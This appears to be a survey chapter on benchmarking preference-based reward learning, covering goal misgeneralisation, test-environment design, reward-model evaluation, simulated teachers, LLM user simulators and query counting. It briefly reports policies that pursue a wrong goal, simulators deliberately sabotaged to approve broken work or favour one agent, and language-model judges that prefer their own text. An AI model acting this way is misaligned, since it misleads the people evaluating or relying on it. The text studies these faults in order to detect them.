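Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that standard training, which maximises average return, can fail to correct a wrong goal. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, a share α of the training environments are distinguishing, and training stops within ε of the best average return. A policy that ignores the true goal in every distinguishing environment loses at most α on average, so it can meet the stopping condition if α is no larger than ε. If 90% of deployment environments are distinguishing and pursuing the wrong goal lowers the return by more than 0.5 in each, the policy loses more than 0.45 on average.

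The alternative is to minimise worst-case expected regret. An adversary selects the environments where the policy's regret is highest. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, it selects mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. A policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best return under any mix of the available environments.

In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes needed about 10% of the mazes to be distinguishing ones to learn the true goal in two of three tasks, and about 1% in the third. Methods that selected high-regret mazes usually needed fewer. The strongest method, which calculated the best possible return exactly, succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But when the same method had to estimate the best return from experience, it did worse than random selection in a task with keys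 and chests.

This approach can correct the policy but not the reward. If the delivery robot's reward is −t, the wet shortcut produces no regret under that reward, so an adversary that uses it has no basis for selecting the shortcut. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in distinguishing environments, which the robot lacks. Designers of a simulated benchmark know the intended reward, though, so they can use the same kind of search to find revealing test environments.

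Scoring the policy on the suspected wrong goal is also useful. The robot that takes the wet shortcut gets −4 under −t, the best possible score, so it is pursuing speed competently. The robot that takes the 9-minute route scores badly on both goals, so it is pursuing neither competently. In the mazes, ordinary training produced policies with high returns on the wrong goal, which confirmed that they had kept their abilities.

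### Asking about environments that do not exist yet

The robot could avoid learning −t if its queries included wet floors. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) presents CRED, a method that generates environments for such queries. CRED assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. To construct a query, it draws several sets of weights, trains a policy for each and compares the resulting routes. It also varies the environment, for example by changing grass to gravel, and searches for the version in which the answer would reveal most about the weights. In the dry building, such a method could generate a query about whether the owner would accept a wet patch in a corridor to save two minutes.

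Tung and colleagues tested CRED on grid maps with four types of terrain and on street maps. They learned the reward weights for the grids on one map and tested them on three others. They learned the weights for the streets on an artificial network with 9 junctions and tested them on real map data with a much wider range of distances and travel times. In each test environment, they trained a policy on the learned weights and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward. The table shows the average loss of true reward.

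| Method | Grid maps | Street maps |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from random routes | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Queries from a policy for the average weights | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| The same, with invented environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Different sets of weights, no invented environments | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED | 0.70% | 0.01% |

CRED needed both of its components, because neither alone did better than random routes. Its advantage over all the baselines was statistically significant on the grids but not on the streets. The results come from 10 simulated users.

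Percentages of total reward are also hard to compare between tasks, because they depend on the zero point of the reward. In the delivery example, getting −10 instead of −6 is a loss of 67%. If every delivery also earned 100 points, the same choice would give 90 instead of 94, a loss of 4%. Normalised regret would be 2 in both cases. The street-map reward strongly favours reaching the destination, which may be one reason all the losses there look small.

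CRED can only generate queries about features it already represents. Tung and colleagues assume that the features are known and that the true reward applies in the new environments, so their test covers new combinations of terrain but not a new kind of terrain.

### Suites that change one thing at a time

When several things change between training and test, it is hard to tell which one caused a low score. *DERAIL*, by Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), is a set of small tasks that each test one ability. In its test of starting states, an agent moves through a branching tree with a reward at the end of each branch. The expert starts at the root and always goes right, to the best reward. The learner starts on the left branch, where the demonstrations don't show which way to go. Preference queries have an advantage over demonstrations here, because comparing the two endings on the left would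 show which is better.

Another pair of tasks tests for a built-in bias towards prolonging episodes. Each step earns +1 in the first task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the second, so it should stop early. Freire and colleagues found that two implementations of a common imitation method matched the expert in the first task but did worse than random in the second. Both implementations had this bias, and on the first task alone it would have looked like successful learning.

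*MAGICAL*, by Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), tests whether a robot can still achieve the goal of a demonstration when the scene changes. People demonstrate tasks such as pushing coloured blocks into a region, always from the same starting arrangement. The tests change the layout, colours, shapes, number of blocks or physics one at a time, and one test combines all the changes that apply to the task. Another test moves everything by at most 5% of the possible range, and failure there suggests that the robot has memorised its movements. Toyer and colleagues found that existing imitation methods depended heavily on the original scene. Standard remedies, such as training on altered images, helped with small visual changes but not when the new scene required substantially different behaviour.

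*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies the idea to current robot models. It adds 22 changes made before a task begins and 20 made while the robot is working, such as moving the target. Success rates for the 17 models tested ranged from 64% to 99% without changes and fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points when changes occurred during the task. The ranking also shifted, with FastWAM ahead of π0.5 under normal conditions (97.8% against 93.3%) but behind it when changes occurred during the task (70.1% against 73.8%).

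The effect of a change also depended on its timing. LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of trials when the receiving object was moved before the start, but in 29% when it was moved midway. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with success in 6% of trials when the change came before the start and 61% when it came midway.

Testing each change separately, however, can miss how badly a model performs when changes are combined. For one pair of changes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.6% and 94.2% of trials when each occurred alone. If the two caused failures independently, it would succeed in about 66% of trials with both, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. Four other models showed similarly sharp drops. A suite therefore needs some combined tests, as in MAGICAL, as well as single-change tests, which help to identify the causes of failure.

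MAGICAL and LIBERO-Pro2.0 evaluate behaviour rather than learned rewards. A preference-learning benchmark could use the changes they test, but would have to add the freeze-and-retrain protocol to find out whether the reward or the policy had failed.

### New prompts for reward models

For language models, a new environment usually means new prompts and responses. A fixed test set covers few of them, and developers may tune their reward models to it. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, by Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), describes PMDC, a method that instead searches a large pool for cases where reward models disagree.

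Luo and colleagues rewrote prompts from six existing benchmarks, drew 1,000 of them and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. They rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B, they then selected the pairs of responses with the largest value of

|[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|.

If reward model A scores two responses 0.9 and 0.2 while B scores them 0.3 and 0.8, the difference between their margins is |0.7 − (−0.5)| = 1.2, so the pair is very useful for deciding between the two models. If both models prefer the same response by the same margin, the difference is 0. Ten reward models form 45 pairs, and ten comparisons for each pair gave 450 in total, instead of the 10,000 needed to judge every pair of responses. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better response in each comparison, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into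 a ranking.

The ranking differed considerably from that of RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores highly on that benchmark, came last and agreed with the judge on only 24.9% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%. The order was stable over five runs with different prompts, whereas rankings from randomly drawn cases varied much more.

When two models disagree about which response is better, one must be right and the other wrong, so the ten models' agreement rates average about 50% however good the models are. The rates therefore don't measure general accuracy. The method also cannot find an error that all the models share.

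It is unclear whether this ranking predicts useful behaviour better than the fixed benchmark's. PMDC's top model is the one whose DPO policy failed to improve in Frick and colleagues' experiment, while its bottom model produced gains for all four language models tested by Shang and colleagues. The judge's preferences may explain part of the discrepancy. In one published case, about lemmings jumping off cliffs, the low-ranked Skywork model chose a shorter answer and the judge chose a more comprehensive one. Three language-model judges agreed with a majority of three researchers on 92.5% to 94.5% of cases, but this does not rule out a bias towards length, because people can also favour longer answers.

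PMDC is an efficient way to find informative test cases, especially for choosing between a few reward models. Testing 100 models would require 49,500 comparisons, or ten for each of the 4,950 pairs.

### New people and new tasks

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular person wants. It contains 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. In each pair, a language model wrote one response to meet the asker's personal criteria and the other to avoid meeting them. Human raters scored the responses from 1 to 5. Responses written to meet the personal criteria averaged 4.8 to 4.9 on those criteria, and the others averaged about 1.5. The two kinds of response differed much less in general quality, although those written to meet the criteria were also somewhat more helpful (about 4.9 against 4.4).

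The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. The models received no information about the person in this main test, so their success must come from general quality or from wishes that many people share, and it does not show that they can adapt to an individual. Adding the person's past questions to the input lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned this history into explicit criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original result.

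Reward models' accuracy on the benchmark also correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting responses, with rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations are higher than those for two other personalised test sets (0.03 to 0.14), but they are based on six reward models, so they could easily be due to chance.

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, developed CLIPR to transfer one person's preferences to new tasks. CLIPR asks a user questions and writes the answers as rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." A language model then applies the rules to new requests. If its accuracy drops unexpectedly, CLIPR can ask another question, but it keeps the revised rules only if they work at least as well as the old ones on earlier decisions.

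In a study with 30 participants, CLIPR and two other methods learned preferences for kitchen tasks. Hyk and Saisubramanian then tested the methods on 14 familiar types of task and 41 shifted ones, which included new objects, different social situations and tasks outside the kitchen.

| Method | Familiar tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR, written rules | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| GATE, full conversation | 69.5% | 85.3% |
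| CIPHER, inferred from corrections | 61.4% | 80.5% |

CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER all did better on the shifted tasks than on familiar ones, probably because the shifted tasks were easier. Their raw generalisation gaps are therefore negative, but this doesn't show that the shift improved their understanding of the user. CLIPR led GATE by 14.5 points on familiar tasks but by only 2 on shifted ones, where Hyk and Saisubramanian report a significant advantage for CLIPR only over CIPHER. Usefully, the written rules can be moved between systems. In separate tests, rules learned with one language model often worked about as well with another, though this varied by task and model.

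The study tests new situations but not new preferences. The same seven dimensions, such as hot or cold drinks and healthy or indulgent food, appear in both the learning and test tasks. Participants also followed a fixed preference profile instead of their own tastes. CLIPR assumes that preferences are stable, and a user whose tastes change with the situation would be harder to learn from.

### When the training data cannot settle the question

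One objection to many generalisation tests is that they require information the method never had. In the dry building, −t and −t − 2m fit every answer equally well, so neither more data from that building nor a better learning algorithm can distinguish them. A method that assumes owners dislike wheel marks will do well in the new building if they do and badly otherwise.

Designers can partly answer this by choosing goals that people would guess. Toyer and colleagues chose demonstrations that should let a human observer infer the task, although they expected robots to need information beyond demonstrations of a single task. A language model might similarly have learned that most building owners dislike dirty floors. Such background knowledge is useful, but tests of it should include some people with unusual preferences, or they will reward methods that treat everyone as typical.

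When background knowledge is not enough, a fair test must let the method ask questions or act cautiously. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise note that if every environment available before deployment is non-distinguishing, other assumptions may be necessary, such as access to an expert who can advise the agent at a cost.

For the delivery robot, one query comparing the two routes in the new building would normally be enough. The intended rewards differ by 4 points, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts a correct answer 98% of the time. The benchmark should count this query against the feedback budget and also report the regret without it. Otherwise, a method that asks in every new building would seem to generalise better than one that learned w properly the first time.

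If the robot cannot ask, it can limit its possible regret. Suppose it has only a range for w, from 0 to 4. The wet route is worth −4 − 3w and the dry one −6. The wet route could score up to 10 points less than the dry one (if w = 4), while the dry route could score at most 2 points less than the wet one (if w = 0), so the dry route is the cautious choice. If the dry route took 12 minutes, it could score up to 8 points less and the wet route at most 4 less, so the wet route would be the cautious choice. The cautious choice therefore depends on the range of preferences considered possible, and a benchmark that rewards caution has to give every method the same range.

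## Simulated teachers and real people as the source of answers

The robot's owner can answer a single query about two routes in a few seconds, but a benchmark needs many answers. Ten training runs with 2,000 queries each require 20,000 answers for one method on one task, which would take a person about 56 hours at ten seconds per answer. Most benchmarks for preference-based reinforcement learning therefore use a simulated teacher.

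Simulation also gives every method the same teacher, so differences in results don't depend on who happened to answer. Designers also know the reward behind the simulated answers, which lets them compute regret. Nobody knows a real person's reward function, and asking for it doesn't help much. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that researchers would have to interpret people's reports using assumptions about the biases they want to study.

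Benchmark designers who use a simulated teacher have to assume that it makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. If it doesn't, a method may do well only because it suits the simulated teacher.

### SimTeacher

The simulated teacher in *B-Pref*, SimTeacher, is the usual starting point for work on robotics tasks. Lee and colleagues gave it five settings. When it receives two short clips of behaviour, it goes through these steps:

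1. If the total reward of both clips is below a skip threshold, it gives no answer.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it rates the clips as equally good.
3. Otherwise it picks clip A with probability e^(βG(A)) / (e^(βG(A)) + e^(βG(B))).
4. With probability ε, it then reports the opposite of its choice.

G is the clip's total reward, with less weight on earlier steps. In a clip of H steps, the reward at step t has weight γ^(H−t), so the last step always has weight 1.

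The rationality constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach perfect consistency. For the two routes in the second building, whose rewards are 1 point apart, a teacher with β = 1 picks the better route 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it 99% of the time. These figures depend on the units of the reward. If the designers expressed the same reward in seconds instead of minutes, the routes would be 60 points apart and a teacher with β = 1 would almost never be wrong.

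The discount γ makes the teacher short-sighted by giving later steps more weight. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last seven steps carry just over half the total weight, and the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last. An owner who judged clips this way would hardly react to wet floor at the start of a trip.

The two thresholds need to fit each task because reward sizes differ between tasks. Lee and colleagues set them to a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length, so the teacher becomes more demanding as the agent improves. This rule assumes positive rewards. In B-Pref, a skip threshold of 0 turns skipping off, but the delivery robot's rewards are all negative, so the same threshold would make the teacher skip every query.

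B-Pref uses six versions of this teacher. Apart from Oracle, each has one change:

| Teacher | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Often errs when the clips are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Declines to compare two bad clips |
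| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Reports ties |

The Mistake teacher's error rate is 10%, twice the rate implied by the assumption of Christiano and colleagues. Changing one setting at a time shows the effect of each fault, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of the resulting teachers may be like a real person.

### What B-Pref found

The benchmark has four tasks. In two of them a simulated walker or four-legged robot has to walk, and in the other two a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The walking tasks use normalised returns:

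normalised return = average return with preference learning / average return with the true reward.

A score of 1 means learning from preferences worked as well as training on the true reward. The robot-arm tasks use the success rate instead. Normalised returns, like the percentages in the CRED experiment, depend on the reward's zero point. With negative rewards such as the delivery robot's, a policy worse than the one trained on the true reward gets a score above 1.

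Lee and colleagues compared PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' approach with a newer training algorithm. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without any reward, so that the earliest queries show varied behaviour, and it rescores all past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially with the robot arm.

Both methods learned fairly efficiently from Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. A standard remedy for wrong labels, which trains the reward model towards 95% confidence instead of 100%, barely helped. Ties and skipped queries did no harm, and on the four-legged robot they were more useful than forced choices.

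Stoc's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, which both methods assume. Its poor results are therefore probably due to how little a noisy answer reveals, rather than to a wrong model of the teacher.

Lee and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare ways of choosing queries for PEBBLE on the four-legged robot. One approach picks pairs at random. Another picks pairs on which the reward model is uncertain, either because several copies of it disagree or because its prediction is close to 50%. A third spreads the queries over as many different situations as possible. Choosing uncertain pairs worked best, while spreading queries out was no better than random choice and took longer to compute. The Equal teacher judged more of the uncertain pairs to be ties, but choosing them still led to higher returns. Shifting more of the queries to early or late in training made little difference on most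 tasks.

These results may not carry over to people. Pairs with uncertain reward-model predictions may also be hard for people to judge, in which case people would make more mistakes on the queries this method selects. Experiments with the Mistake teacher can't detect this effect because that teacher errs equally often on every pair.

### Mistakes that depend on the clips

Suppose the delivery robot's owner answers 100 queries, and in ten of them the quicker route is worse because it crosses wet floor. If 10% of the answers are wrong at random, about one of those ten will be wrong, and the robot can still learn from the other nine that wet floor matters. If the owner instead can't see the wet patches in the video and judges only by time, the error rate is still 10%, but all ten wet-floor answers are wrong, so the robot learns −t, which depends only on time.

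*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studies errors of this kind by replacing the constant ε with a function N(A, B), the probability of a wrong answer for clips A and B. In one version, errors become more likely as the clips become more similar. In another, they depend on the difference in how much force the robot applies at its joints, since violent movement can look unstable. A third places errors on the pairs whose predicted returns under the reward model are closest, and hybrid versions combine this with one of the others.

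They tested these on three simulated walking and running tasks with RIME, a method designed to cope with wrong answers. RIME keeps answers that roughly agree with the reward model's own prediction and reverses those that strongly contradict it. The table shows the average final returns over five runs, with 10% and 40% of the answers wrong.

| Where the errors fall | HalfCheetah 10% | HalfCheetah 40% | Walker 10% | Walker 40% | Quadruped 10% | Quadruped 40% |
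|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 652 | 309 | 848 | 120 | 575 | 102 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 270 | 777 | 360 | 443 | 89 |
| Large differences in force | 642 | 114 | 905 | 271 | 568 | 107 |
| Reward model uncertain | 550 | 2 | 918 | 113 | 460 | 120 |
| Similar clips and model uncertain | 562 | 0 | 762 | 170 | 326 | 91 |

The returns varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations often above 100, so only large differences are informative. The clearest is on HalfCheetah, where the agent still learned something with 40% random errors but nothing when the same number of errors fell on uncertain pairs. When the model's prediction is near 50%, neither answer contradicts it strongly, which may be why RIME has trouble finding these errors. Across all the non-random error types tested, including one designed to get past RIME's filter, returns at the 10% error level were lower than with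 random errors in 20 of 24 combinations of task and error type.

RIME's filter often did not help. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that don't try to detect wrong answers, including PEBBLE. RIME did not come first in 94% of the cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Someone relying on a benchmark with only random errors could therefore choose a filter that doesn't help with more realistic ones.

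Some concentrated errors do little damage. Two similar clips usually have similar rewards, so ranking them in the wrong order teaches the reward model little that is false. Li and colleagues saw this when the teachers were vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the smallest model gave wrong answers 46% of the time, mostly on similar images. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of answers was wrong at random. Two larger models made far fewer mistakes, but their errors did slightly more harm than random errors at the same rate. In a harder task with a robot arm and a football, the three models' error rates ranged from 29.6% to 46.3%, and no agent learned the task.

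An error rate alone therefore describes a teacher poorly. A benchmark should also report how often the teacher errs on the comparisons that determine behaviour, such as those with wet shortcuts.

### When the learner has the wrong model of the teacher

A method that learns from answers needs a model of how a person's reward leads to their choices. In the second building, the dry route is worth −8 and the wet one −5 − 2w. A consistent owner always chooses the dry route, which reveals only that w is above 1.5. An owner who follows the Bradley-Terry model chooses it 73% of the time. With enough repeated answers, the robot can estimate that rate and work out that the routes are 1 point apart, so w = 2. The robot can therefore learn more from the less consistent owner if it knows how the inconsistency arises.

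Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of people who act on their preferences rather than answer queries. They gave the simulated people biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and inferred rewards from their behaviour. In small random environments, all but one of the biases had some setting at which a correctly modelled biased person's behaviour revealed more about their rewards than a perfectly rational person's did. For example, a rational driver may stay in lane whether they like high or low speeds, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake.

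Inference went badly wrong when it treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, and the result could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Getting the type of bias right but its strength slightly wrong still gave better results than assuming noise.

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper package on its merits and buys the flashy one. A robot that doesn't know this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot thinks they had, and the robot learns something close to the opposite of that reward. The same could happen to the delivery robot if its owner's map leaves out the dry corridor.

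Researchers disagree about how much small errors in the model matter. The theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which needs the same kind of model but infers a reward from a person's actions instead of their answers to queries.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the learned reward with a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the rewards are nearly unrelated. They find that if the learner has the person's discount factor wrong by any amount, the distance can be as large as about 0.5. The same holds for an error in what the person believes about the environment's dynamics.

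Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99. Adding 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the person's reward doesn't change their behaviour. Under the learner's discount factor, however, the term that leaves behaviour unchanged is 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which differs by 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ varies by 10,000 between states, this difference varies by 100 and can outweigh the actual reward. The learner can't rule out such a reward from the behaviour alone.

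An error in β, by contrast, is harmless if the robot can adjust both weights. If the owner's true β is 2 and the robot assumes 1, the robot learns a reward twice as large, with a weight of 2 on minutes and 4 on wet metres. One metre of wet floor still equals two minutes, so the best route stays the same. But if the robot fixes the weight on minutes at 1, it will get w wrong.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, but their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under an extra condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

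expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's true behaviour and the model,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly speaking, the condition requires that once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase never makes it more attractive again. Small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward in their experiments with grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including tests with data from real people.

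Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown this condition usually holds, and they point out that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. Theirs is a worst-case result, though, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to establish it. They suggest that restricting the rewards a learner considers might avoid the problem. For example, a robot that considers only −t − wm can't learn an arbitrary shaping term.

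According to the theory, a method that succeeds with one teacher may fail with a slightly different one. Benchmark designers therefore have to test each method directly with teachers that violate its assumptions.

### Language models playing users

SimTeacher can only compare clips. To test the delivery robot when it asks "Do you mean never, or only if there's another way?", a benchmark needs a teacher that can hold a conversation. Benchmarks now often use language models for this.

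The most thorough comparison with people uses tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about flights and online orders. A language model normally plays the customer, and an automatic check compares the final state of the database with the correct one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. Three separate groups covered all the tasks. They then compared 31 language models playing the customer with the people who had done so.

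They combined six scores from 0 to 100 into a User-Sim Index. Four compare behaviour using the formula 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100, where M is the simulator's value for some feature and H is the people's value. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. The other two scores compare the agent's success rates at different levels of difficulty and the ratings users gave after the conversation. The table shows the scores for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and for people compared with one another.

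| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Amount of information given | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index (average) | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for about 40% of the total gap, so the index partly measures things that may not matter to a benchmark, such as how often the user is polite. But some differences made the agent's job easier, since simulators tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and at higher rates with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

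The amount of information matters most for the delivery robot. A simulated owner might begin with "Take this to Anna in room 12 and avoid wet floor unless the detour is over two minutes per metre," while a person might just say "This is for Anna, mind the floor." A method that needs no clarifying questions with the simulator could need several with the person, so its apparent query efficiency would come from the simulator.

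Making a simulator more lifelike is difficult. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, and four models trained specifically for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored only 46.9 to 67.2. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to correct the faults they had found, some features improved, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

The study also casts doubt on the automatic check. The people who played the customer judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They may have overlooked some errors in the database, but the check doesn't measure what users experience.

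Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 tau-bench shopping tasks, success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated user to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Readers could mistake a gap of that size between two agents for real progress.

They also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. The researchers had set these levels by running each task five times with a simulated user. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 31% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of runs, it succeeded 39% of the time. Chance explains part of the first gap, since a task that happened to fail five times will tend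 to do better on a new attempt, but it explains less of the second.

The simulator represented some groups better than others. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, in 39.4% of tasks compared with 50.6% for the first. A benchmark that uses one simulated user would miss this difference.

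Failures with simulated users also had different causes from failures with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of those with simulated users, but only 24% of those with people. Human users more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A developer who relied on simulated failures would put too little work into handling such mistakes.

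Participants in both studies acted out written instructions and had no stake in the result. Real customers with their own money and travel plans may differ from simulators even more.

### Faults that simulator tests miss

Several research groups have published tests that score how good a simulated user is. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, checked whether these tests detect serious faults. They took real sessions in which people had worked with an AI agent on things like web apps and games, and had a simulator replay each user's part with a new agent. They then sabotaged the simulator in ten ways, such as making it pursue a different goal, approve broken work, stop too early or favour one agent. A test suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its scores was reliably lower for the sabotaged replays than for the normal ones.

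Two of the four existing suites detected six faults and one detected five. The fourth, the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index, detected none. It compares features averaged over many conversations, and these averages can stay much the same when the simulator's requests are wrong.

All four missed the favouritism towards one agent, which is especially damaging in a benchmark. If a simulated owner overlooks half of all wheel marks, every robot looks better than it is, but their ranking may stay the same. If the owner overlooks only one robot's marks, that robot can rise in the ranking without being any better. This could happen in practice, because language models sometimes prefer text they wrote themselves.

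Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a three-level suite that checks whether the simulator ranks agents as real users do, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents. The suite detected all ten faults, though the same researchers designed both. It was much less reliable at identifying individual bad replays. A threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the sabotaged replays also rejected 90% of the normal ones.

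They then applied the suite to six simulators on 351 real sessions, with nine agents to rank. The simulator from an earlier project, SimulatorArena, agreed best with the reference ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher on both measures of realistic behaviour, but its correlation was only 0.44. Of the 36 possible pairs of agents, SimulatorArena therefore ordered 30 correctly and the Sonnet 5 simulator 26. The difference is small, but it shows that a more lifelike simulator doesn't necessarily rank agents more accurately. The reference ranking also has a weakness, because one language model interpreted the reactions of both real and simulated users.

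### What would justify using a simulator

Simulated teachers are hard to replace in controlled experiments. Researchers can raise a simulated teacher's share of wrong answers from 10% to 20% while changing nothing else, which they couldn't do with a group of people. They can also test a new method with exactly the same teacher as earlier methods, even years later. And a bad result with a perfect teacher is informative by itself, since a method that can't learn from flawless answers is unlikely to do better with flawed ones.

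A claim that one method is better than another for real people needs more evidence. The most direct check is whether people's answers rank the methods in the same order as the simulator's do. The SimulatorArena result suggests that realistic wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for the rankings to match. The check also needs enough methods, because with only three, a random ranking has a one in six chance of getting the whole order right.

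Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Benchmark reports should then state whether the ranking and main conclusions hold with people. They also advise testing a simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it.

The smaller set has to contain enough of the queries that matter. Suppose people answer 200 of the delivery robot's queries and get 10% wrong. The standard error of that error rate is about 2 percentage points. If only 20 of the queries involve wet shortcuts, the standard error for those is about 7 points, which is too large to distinguish an owner who rarely overlooks wet floor from one who often does. The designers should therefore include more wet shortcuts than would occur naturally.

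Measuring regret still requires a known reward when people give the answers. Designers can assign participants a preference, such as "a metre of wet floor is as bad as two minutes of delay", as Hyk and Saisubramanian did with their preference profiles. This shows what mistakes people make when they apply a known reward, but not how they would answer about their own floors. A second group could answer according to their own preferences and then choose between the resulting routes without knowing which method produced them.

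## How many queries a method needs

People's answers are usually the most expensive part of preference learning. A method is query-efficient if it learns good behaviour from few answers. Published estimates of the reduction in queries from better methods range from none to a thousandfold, partly because researchers count different things and compare methods at different budgets.

### What to count

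The simplest unit for counting queries is the comparison, but some comparisons take much more work than others. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of choosing which two responses to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models each wrote a response. Another language model, the judge, scored responses one at a time, so the work depends on how many responses it has to score. Choosing a pair at random requires two scores per prompt, while MaxMin, which pairs the best response with the worst, requires all 30. For 10,000 comparisons, random choice therefore takes 20,000 scores and MaxMin takes 300,000. DeltaQwen requires none, because it always treats a large model's response as better than a small one's.

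When people answer the queries, time is often a better unit than the number of queries. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022), a person taught simulated robots. Collecting all the answers took between 22 minutes and about an hour, depending on the task. These times include waiting for the robots to train, so they overstate the time spent answering. The person could skip a query, but it still counted against the query budget. A benchmark that didn't count skipped queries would favour methods that produce queries people can't answer.

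A benchmark can combine people's time and computing time into one total by converting both to money. Because prices change, it should also publish the raw counts. The total should include the cost of clarifying questions.

### Four efficiency metrics

A learning curve shows performance at each number of queries. The table gives invented curves for two delivery robots. The score is 100 × (1 − normalised regret), so choosing at random scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

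| Queries | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 76 |
| Robot B | 0 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 95 |

Four metrics summarise such curves, and they disagree about which robot is better:

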